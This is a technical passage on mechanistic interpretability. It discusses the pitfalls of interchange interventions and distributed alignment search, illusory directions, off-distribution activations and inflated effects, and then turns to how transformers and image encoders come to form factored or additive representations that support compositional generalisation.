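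Another option is to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map. In the same Pythia model, an eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while RevNets with one or two layers became nearly perfect only later. So the map could be simpler as the model learned the task. But researchers have not agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. They had the same debate about linear and non-linear probes and never settled it.

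Comparing maps of equal complexity avoids the need for such a rule. Saha and colleagues, for example, compared their learned maps with equally distorting random ones and with maps trained on shuffled targets. For interchange interventions, the corresponding check is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised network. If the map does just as well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

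Testing the map on new inputs rules out a map that memorised whole sentences, but not one that learned to do the task. The lookup table in the proof has no entries for new inputs, but the RevNets got high scores for the random Pythia models on sentences that did not occur in the RevNets' training data.

A stricter test used different names in training and testing. The RevNet then failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a rotation also did fairly well. In this case, requiring generalisation to new names distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not.

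Generalisation to new objects is evidence that something has learned the rule, but it could be the map rather than the network. In the equality task, the objects are lists of random numbers, so practically every object in the test data was new, and the maps still exceeded 80% on a random network. A map that has learned to compare two objects can compare new ones too.

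## When does a successful intervention mislead?

A rotation has much less freedom than a RevNet to do the task by itself. But even a swap along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The intervention then succeeds without showing where the network stores the variable.

### Two ineffective directions that work together

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network copies x. The third neuron carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output.

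If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the first neuron from the source leaves the output at 1, and so does copying the second, which is 0 in both runs. Along the direction halfway between these two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activations differ by 4/√2, so a swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had copied the third neuron, although that neuron is still 1. This happens because the difference in the first neuron has moved the second to 2, a value that no input produces.

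The general recipe is

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

for two perpendicular unit vectors. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can't tell such a direction from the third neuron, because its loss depends only on the output.

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later.

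### The position of a name in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using the Mary and John task. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these heads but contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the name's position in that MLP's hidden activation, and another in the model's main activation vector after layer 8. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and tried again. (No direction in the main vector is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three important name-copying heads ignore when choosing where to attend.) They measured how far each swap lowered the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, where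 100% makes the two names equally likely:

| What they swapped | Drop in log odds | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Main vector: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Main vector: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Main vector: same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

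Copying the whole MLP activation slightly favoured the right name, but copying only one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that name. At a typical log odds of 3.5, the odds would fall from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The direction in the main vector passed the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation.

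The test sentences had new names, objects and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Replacing an MLP activation's component along one direction with its value from another prompt could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output was removed. This may explain the earlier finding that editing an MLP's weights can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

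### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the effects Makelov et al. describe are simply facts about distributed representations.

Their first objection is that removing the disconnected part can also disqualify a good direction. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on the vector's length, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the shortfall, but it raises the output to 5, so the third neuron passes. The illusory direction also passes, because with a single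 output every direction has the same effective part after rescaling. Neither version of the test can therefore separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange the directions' roles.

The reply also disputes the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues read a flip rate of 4% as a failure to find any structure, especially because their own DAS direction in the main vector reached 70%. They add that log odds can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds drop by about 50%, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three parts that each have a 50% effect could together reverse the answer.

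The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to do this, and these might not work for other facts.

Despite their dispute, neither group thinks that GPT-2 normally relies on this MLP for the name's position. A researcher would have suspected a problem from the very low interchange accuracy, but not from a score based on log odds, unless they also copied the whole activation.

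### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps often produce activations outside the network's natural range, as happened with the dormant neuron. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that enough swaps will produce a point outside almost any shape, except a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

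For three methods, the measured distance between natural and altered activations was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations. The methods were adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS.

A swap may produce an activation containing a pair of values that never occur together. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. A change that the next weight matrix maps to zero can't affect later layers. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the swap preserves that sign. The output is then still correct, and the network computes it the way it normally does.

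Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case with four inputs h₁ to h₄ and three neurons:

- n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "class A" if n₁, n₂ or n₃ is above zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates n₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates n₂. The natural activations for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three. No natural input activates n₃.

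The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs "class A", as intended. But n₁ and n₂, the network's normal routes to that class, are still at zero, and the output comes entirely from n₃.

The same altered activation can have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, with a score of n₃ plus a context signal minus 1. Classes A and B have scores of at least 0.25 between them. With a context signal of 0.9, no natural activation leads to C, but the altered one does because its n₃ is 0.5. With a signal of 0.5, the alteration looks harmless. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

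To address this, they penalise swaps that produce unusual activations. For each swap, they average the activations from natural inputs that already have the intended combination of values. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped activation and this average. In the price-range task with Boundless DAS, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy.

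In a small artificial task with ten classes, training a rotation on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between the natural and altered distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations trained this way also transferred better to classes outside their training data. However, the penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

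### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, even copying only the component along the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than copying the entire vector (140.7% against 123.6%). This is odd if the effect measures what the network does, since copying the entire vector also copies that component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

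They measure an effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which lists how much the log odds rise per unit of each coordinate. To first order, meaning that we treat the log odds as a straight-line function of the activation, copying the whole activation has the effect w·Δ. A swap along a unit vector d adds (d·Δ)d to the base, so its effect is

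e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we add the effects of the parts over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get w·Δ, the effect of the whole, because a rotation doesn't change a dot product. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together have a negative effect.

Suppose w = (1, −1) and Δ = (3, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2. Swapping only the first coordinate has an effect of 3, and swapping only the second has an effect of −1. Swapping the first coordinate alone has a larger effect than copying the whole activation because it leaves out the change in the second coordinate, which would have lowered the log odds.

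Other directions go further. For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

where the bars denote length. Here this is about 3.24, and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −1.24, so the total is still 2.

An effect of 3 could be legitimate if the coordinates hold two variables that push the answer in opposite directions. But the effect can also be too large when only one variable changes. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The input changes only the first coordinate, and copying that coordinate has the full effect of 1. Copying along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changed. If w is instead (0, 1), the first coordinate is disconnected from the answer and the second is dormant, as in Makelov and colleagues'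 construction. Copying the whole activation then has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

### What changes when only the objective changes

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling until the network gives the desired answer a probability of 1. Training therefore favours a larger effect even after the swap has matched the effect of the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and names.

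The experiments began with the last activation before the output, called the readout. Copying the whole readout has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, so this effect serves as the reference value. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, intervening along some direction could have a clearly larger effect, and DAS with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model.

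The researchers then kept the starting directions and changed only the objective. When DAS was trained with a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the input, it ended up a median of 3.0% from the reference. They also tried CDAS, a 2026 variant by Bao and colleagues that makes the whole next-token distribution resemble the one for the source input. Its median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times the reference. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective.

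If every pair in a task contrasts the same two answers, the largest effect of intervening on a single direction is about ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of intervening on the whole activation. Here θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that affects the answer. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, excluding one model whose outputs pass through a cap.

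A second variable with the opposite effect could have explained the excess in some tasks. In one set of grammar tasks, for example, the subject changed from *minister* to *senators*, so both the noun and its number changed. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded the reference in all 84 cases.

New test sentences did not remove the excess either. On new RAVEL prompts, DAS exceeded the reference in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction clearly could. Testing on new inputs removes effects specific to the training examples, but not a shift that all inputs share. More distant tests did reduce the excess. A sentiment direction trained on one template and tested on another had a median effect of only 0.83 times the reference.

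A single activation inside the network may carry only part of the effect, so the reference is the effect of copying the whole activation (whole-state patching). DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested in six small models.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads *I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it* or a negative version, and then rates the film. At layer 10, copying the verb's whole activation had about a tenth of the effect of replacing the input, while copying only its component along the DAS direction had 86%. Holding all later attention weights at their values for the base input reduced the 86% to 9%. Intervening along the DAS direction had changed how much attention the model paid to the verb, which copying the whole activation hardly did.

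Across all places, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of whole-state patching. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where whole-state patching had no clearly positive one, even when another region was patched too. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. CDAS also produced such effects, at 3,720 places, because it is trained to match the output for the source input rather than what the network transmits through that place. When DAS was trained with a squared error to match the local effect of whole-state patching, its effect was close to that local effect.

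Even an untrained direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. The difference between two class averages had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. A direction halfway between these two vectors had 2.11 times the whole-state effect.

### A benchmark that rewards large effects

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven methods for finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. One pair of inputs is *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators*, which call for *is* and *are*. Each test replaces one input's component along the direction with the component from the other input, called the source. A method scores higher the more this swap raises the log odds of the source's verb. The benchmark takes the method's score at the best region of the sentence in each layer and averages these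 scores over layers.

DAS scored highest in all nine Pythia models, and in the one with a billion parameters it scored nearly three times as high as the next best method, a linear probe. But Arora and colleagues also tested the methods on a control task with arbitrary labels, which DAS could partly learn. After they subtracted the control scores, the probe did better than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

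Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with the benchmark's scores for whole-state patching. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on the model. They found that the released code passed the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected the order, the probes and the differences between averages scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS still scored above whole-state patching on all 19 in each of the five models they re-ran.

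DAS could still have led because it found better places to intervene. To check, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured whole-state patching at the regions where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best regions, so nearly all of the lead was excess. This affects the interpretation of the ranking more than the conclusions about grammar. Whole-state patching also revealed the path that Arora and colleagues had traced through the model for words like *any*, which need a word such as *no* earlier in the sentence.

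Interchange accuracy is less sensitive to an excessively large effect and can hide it, because an answer counts as correct however large the effect is. In 317 cases at the readout, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching, but both got every pair right.

### A working protocol

These studies suggest reporting several results alongside a successful swap:

1. **Whole-state patching at the same place.** Use pairs that differ only in the variable of interest, so that the network's response to the source is the right target. If copying everything has no effect, even together with another region, a learned effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. If the learned effect is larger, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend attributing the excess to the training objective and not counting it as stronger evidence. This comparison takes a few runs per pair and no training. It can't catch every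 illusory direction, since the one in the three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as the whole.

2. **No intervention, and a swap of everything except the part.** *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives an example with 73 of 4,096 dimensions. Accuracy was 40.0% without an intervention, 65.5% with the whole activation, 60.5% with the part and 40.0% with the rest. Because the rest had no effect, the part's success can't be due to leaving out something that pushes the answer back. The result also argues against a second, equally effective copy in the remaining dimensions.

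3. **Arbitrary labels and a randomly initialised network.** If the method does as well on either, it may have learned the task itself.

4. **New inputs, at several distances from the training data.** New names and objects rule out a direction that works only for the training examples, and new templates rule out one that depends on the wording. For a claim about systematic binding, the fit also has to work on withheld pairs of items and positions.

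5. **Variables that should stay the same.** Here the base and source should differ in several variables, and the isolation score shows whether the swap copies more than one of them. Whole-state patching is no longer a suitable target, because it is supposed to fail this test. Asking about the other variables in varied contexts can also reveal some of the dormant changes that Grant and colleagues describe, though never all of them.

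6. **Distance from natural activations, and the effect with attention held fixed.** *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags altered activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average relative to the natural variation in each direction. Its default threshold is 2. For a bell-curve distribution in 4,096 dimensions, however, ordinary points are about 64 from the average, so the threshold should come from natural activations at the same place. A large distance calls for a check of which later neurons and attention heads have changed. A small one doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, so the attention test is useful in either case.

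## Why do separate parts arise, and do they help with new combinations?

Training rewards a network only for its outputs, so a network could do many of the tasks described so far with an unrelated vector for every combination of values. Yet many trained networks come close to having a separate part for each variable. This may be because separate parts take up far fewer dimensions, or because they help the network handle combinations that weren't in its training data. The structure may also come from the inputs, in which case training needn't have produced it.

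### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

*Transformers learn factored representations* tests whether networks separate variables that the input doesn't separate for them. It runs five small random processes side by side, each with a hidden state that changes over time. At every step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Every combination of five symbols has its own number, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. A small transformer learns to predict the next token from these numbers alone, and nothing about a number indicates which five symbols it stands for.

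To predict well, the transformer has to estimate the hidden state of each process from the tokens so far. For a process with three states, the estimate is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it varies in two dimensions. (The processes with four symbols work differently, but their estimates also vary in two dimensions.) The transformer could use a joint representation that covers every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers and varies in 242 dimensions. It could instead use a factored representation, which keeps a separate estimate for each of the five processes and varies in only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

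The factored version can lose information. Suppose two hidden switches are each on with probability 0.5. They might be independent, so that all four combinations are equally likely, or they might always agree. The separate estimates are the same in both cases, but the predictions should differ. Factoring loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the tokens so far, knowing the state of one process doesn't help us infer the states of the others. The processes can still influence one another. For example, the tokens reveal the symbols each process emits, so one process can react to another's symbols without breaking conditional independence.

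Conditional independence also suits the last step of a language model, which computes a score for each token as a linear function of the final, rescaled activation. Apart from a shared constant, these scores are log probabilities. If the processes are conditionally independent, the probability of a token is a product with one factor per process, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per process. An additive activation can supply these terms directly. For the same reason, CLIP's caption vectors are additive exactly when the model treats the variables as independent, as Trager and colleagues showed.

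### What the transformers learned

With five independent processes, it took about 100 of the transformer's 120 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in its activations at the start of training. After training, it took only 11, while a joint representation would need 135. Linear regression could read all five estimates from the activations. The full joint representation doesn't fit in 120 dimensions, but transformers with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the outcome.

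A low number of dimensions doesn't show that each process has its own subspace. To find the subspaces, the researchers used what they call vary-one analysis:

1. Fix the symbols of four processes and vary those of the fifth.
2. Record the activations and subtract their average, which removes the contribution of the fixed processes.
3. Repeat this with many other fixed symbols and pool the results.
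4. Find the directions along which the pooled activations vary most. These span the subspace of the fifth process.

The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12 dimensions. A match between these two numbers would show only that the subspaces are linearly independent. The paper treats it as a sign that they are perpendicular, but two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A second measure, overlap, averages the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, so it is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Overlap between the two main directions of each process dropped markedly during training in all ten pairs of processes.

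After training, the separation was already present in the token vectors, before the first layer. The vectors for the 432 tokens varied in about 12 dimensions, which is the number an additive decomposition into five symbols requires. Three of the symbols have three values and need two dimensions each, and the other two have four values and need three each, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The token vectors did not have this structure at the start of training.

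In the next experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on symbols emitted earlier in the chain. Vary-one analysis doesn't work here, because changing one process also changes others. But the activations again shrank to ten dimensions, and regression recovered all five estimates.

The last experiment broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. For example, suppose a token shows that two switches are both on if it is genuine, but gives no information if it is random, leaving each switch with an independent 0.5 chance of being on. If the token is equally likely to be genuine or random, each switch is on with a probability of 0.75. Both are on with a probability of 0.625, not 0.75² ≈ 0.56, so separate estimates no longer contain everything the transformer needs.

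At every noise level, the transformers' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, the final result was almost the same as without noise. With more noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, which improved the transformers' predictions. The paper concludes that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when this makes their predictions less accurate.

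The early phase is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the runs without noise, the activations first fell below ten dimensions and then expanded. A network that learns the most useful dimensions first would also pass through ten on its way to a higher number, and the dimension count alone can't establish that those ten are divided among the processes. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less exact pattern. About 10 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in a network with 32 dimensions, and about 16 did in a network with 64.

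### What reliable generalisation would require

Uselis and colleagues start from the other end and ask what activations must look like if simple classifiers are to handle new combinations. They take an image encoder as given and train one linear classifier per variable on some of the possible combinations. They then impose three conditions:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, there is some activation to which the classifiers assign those values.
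- **Transferability:** whichever permitted set of combinations the classifiers train on, they are right about all combinations. (This implies divisibility.)
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem concerns k yes-or-no variables and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. The permitted sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, one more than half of the total, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single variable. If the three conditions hold, the activations must be exactly additive, and the vector by which each variable shifts the activation must be perpendicular to the vectors for all the others. Conversely, additive activations with perpendicular shifts satisfy the conditions.

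An example with two variables shows why the angles matter. Suppose the activations for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the same coordinates as the inputs, so they form the corners of a square. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Whichever three corners we train on, the boundary for x₁ is at 0.5 on the first coordinate, so the classifier gets the fourth corner right.

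Now let h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), which is still additive but not perpendicular. The four activations are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If we leave out the input (1, 0), the closest remaining examples with different values of x₁ are at (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the boundary falls halfway between them, at 1.5 on the first coordinate. The missing input has the activation (1, 0), whose first coordinate is below 1.5, so the classifier predicts x₁ = 0 when the true value is 1.

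The proof uses the training sets in which only one example has a particular value of variable i:

1. Scale each classifier so that the nearest examples on either side score 1 and −1. An example that is alone on its side must be the nearest one there, so it has one of these scores.
2. Every input is alone on its side in some permitted set. Stability means that the classifier is the same for all these sets, so every input scores exactly 1 or −1 for variable i, whatever the other variables are.
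3. The classifier's weights point along the shortest line from the lone example to the other side, counting weighted averages of the examples there. Comparing neighbouring training sets shows that this line must end at the input that differs only in variable i. Changing variable i therefore always shifts the activation by the same vector, which is the additive form.
4. Changing another variable j doesn't affect the score for variable i, so the shift for j must be perpendicular to the shift for i.

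Linear classifiers can distinguish all combinations of k variables only if the activation has at least k dimensions, however many values each variable has. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations.

### How much depends on stability?

Without stability, classifiers can generalise perfectly from activations that are only roughly additive. If the corner (1, 1) of the earlier square moves to (1.1, 1.1), the activations fail the four-point test by (0.1, 0.1). The classifiers' boundaries move slightly, but classifiers trained on any three corners still get the fourth right for both variables. If the corner moves to (3, 3) instead, a classifier trained without the input (1, 0) gets that input's x₁ wrong. So in this example, generalising to every missing corner requires the activations to be close to additive,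 while exact additivity comes from requiring identical scores.

The proof also needs a stronger kind of stability than the definition suggests. When a linear classifier can separate its training examples, training on cross-entropy increases its weights without limit, and its probabilities approach 0 and 1. In the limit, any two classifiers that get every input right therefore agree on the probabilities, even for the slightly distorted square. The proof works because it compares classifiers after scaling them so that the examples nearest the boundary score 1 and −1. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying looser versions, but they keep it because, without it, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the inputs and change completely with the training set.

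The theorem requires linear classifiers, so it applies to the final vector of an image encoder if linear classifiers take that vector as input. It doesn't apply to a middle layer, because later layers can straighten out a curved arrangement. The encoder also stays fixed, so the combinations are new only to the classifiers. The encoder may have been trained on all of them.

### Measurements on image models

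Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, a similar family called SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. The activations were only partly additive, and the angles only partly matched the prediction. The average absolute cosine between the vectors of different variables was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder and 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same variable. Training seems to move the variables towards right angles, but two random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these models, would average only about 0.03.

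To measure generalisation, the researchers trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with more additive activations tended to be more accurate on the new combinations. This trend held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was close to 100%. An untrained version of CLIP scored low on both additivity and accuracy.

This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that additivity causes the better generalisation. A model that distinguishes shapes and colours poorly might score low on both measures for that reason alone. A more direct test would be to change how additive one model is while keeping everything else the same.

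### Structure that was there before training

Even an untrained network can have structured activations. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) calls a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. The paper shows that networks with random weights preserve this property in the limit of infinite width. In such networks, the similarity of two activations depends only on the similarity of the two inputs, so each layer passes the property to the next.

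Some of the structure in a network's activations can thus come from its inputs, which fits Trager and colleagues' finding that caption vectors were partly additive even in an untrained text encoder. To show that a network *learned* to separate variables, researchers need to compare it with a network that has the same architecture and inputs but random weights, because only the difference between the two can count as learned.

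The experiment with five hidden processes avoids most of this problem because its tokens are arbitrary numbers. Two tokens that share four of their five symbols are initially no more alike than two that share none, so the transformer can't get the division from its input. But a list of letters already separates the letters from their positions, so the comparison with an untrained network is essential for inputs of that kind.

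Compositional structure in this sense is a weaker condition than the additive form. A network that gives every combination its own unrelated vector also meets it, because any two different combinations are then equally dissimilar. Random networks approach this extreme as they get deeper. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, in the limit of infinite depth, a random ReLU network represents only the full combination, not its parts. A classifier that uses such activations can memorise its training examples but can't generalise to new combinations.

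### What a linear readout can do with new combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld then ask what a model can learn if its activations have this structure and stay fixed while only a linear readout is trained. Such kernel models approximate the training of very wide networks. For a new input, they output a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples.

Suppose inputs have two parts. A new combination shares one part with some training examples and nothing with the rest. Let the similarity be s₁ if one part matches and s₀ if none does. The output is then

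f(x₁, x₂) = s₀A + (s₁ − s₀)[A₁(x₁) + A₂(x₂)]

where A is the sum of all the weights, A₁(x₁) is the sum of the weights of the examples that share the first part, and A₂(x₂) is the same for the second part. So for new combinations the model can only add a term for one part to a term for the other, even if it can memorise arbitrary answers for the combinations it has seen.

This rules out some simple forms of reasoning. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the scores for AC and DF must have the same sum as the scores for AF and DC. But AC and DF should score high and AF and DC low, so the model can't get all four right. When inputs have three or more parts, the model can also use smaller combinations that occurred in training. This makes some more complicated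 tasks possible in principle, but Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways models fail at tasks they could solve.

One way a model can fail on new combinations is called a memorisation leak. In one example, a model learns to add two numbers from −4 to 4 but trains only on pairs that include 0. Suppose each number accounts for 40% of the representation and the specific pair for the remaining 20%. The model gets every training example right, but for new pairs it predicts only two-thirds of the correct sum, so 3 + 3 gives 4. Gradient descent spreads each learned answer across the whole representation, including the pair-specific part, and the share stored there is missing when the pair is new. Without a pair-specific part, this loss doesn't occur. This may help explain why the more additive image models generalised better, since the pair-specific part is an interaction that the additive form leaves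 out.

The other failure is learning a shortcut. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides between category 1 and category 2. The hardest version withholds from training all inputs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining inputs, the features indicate 1 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 2. The answer is therefore category 1 in two-thirds of cases when the first feature decides, and category 2 in two-thirds when the second decides. A model can learn to answer from the context alone and memorise the exceptions, but this shortcut is always wrong on the withheld inputs. The kernel models got either all or none of the withheld inputs right, depending on their depth and type of neuron.

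Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar errors in deep networks trained in the ordinary way. They tested three kinds of image network on pictures of several digits or objects side by side. On the context task, all three did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the easier ones. On the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were too close to zero, and the error shrank when the training pairs were more varied. The theory doesn't cover networks whose internal representations change a lot during training, and such networks may avoid these limits.

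### Compositional activations without compositional behaviour

Networks with compositional activations can still fail on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues cite several studies in which CLIP and similar models fail on unusual combinations of familiar things.

One possible explanation is that the structure exists only for combinations in the network's training data. DISCOVER's withheld-pair tests can't rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the analysis, not from the network's training.

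A simple network shows how the structure could break down. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0, 1 or 2, and let

h = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

For the six combinations whose sum is at most 2, the last term is zero and the activation is exactly additive. If training includes only these six, an analysis of them will show perfectly additive structure. But the activation for (2, 2) is 6, not the 4 that an additive rule predicts, and later layers trained only on those six may respond to it incorrectly.

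Some evidence suggests that the structure often extends to combinations absent from training. The transformers trained on hidden processes read eight tokens at a time, which allows about 10²¹ sequences. Even billions of training examples cover a tiny share of these, so the structure must hold for many sequences the transformer never saw. But every individual token occurred in training, so this doesn't show what would happen with a withheld combination of symbols. The image models were also partly additive on 180,000 combinations of shape, colour, size, orientation and position in artificial images. They probably hadn't seen most of these combinations, although this is hard to check without their full training data.

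Missing structure can't be the whole explanation, because the failure can also occur when the activation is perfectly regular. In the example with h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), all four activations are exactly additive, but the classifier still gets the combination missing from training wrong. The kernel models with the memorisation leak have the same regular pattern of similarities for old and new combinations. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' example of three features in two dimensions, a probe fails on a new combination even though that combination's activation is exactly the sum of its parts.

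To tell these explanations apart in a particular network, researchers could withhold some combinations from its training and fit an additive formula or a TPR to its activations for the rest. If the activation for a withheld combination differs from the prediction, and replacing it with the prediction corrects the output, the network is building the activation incorrectly. If the activation matches the prediction but the output is still wrong, later layers are using the activation incorrectly.
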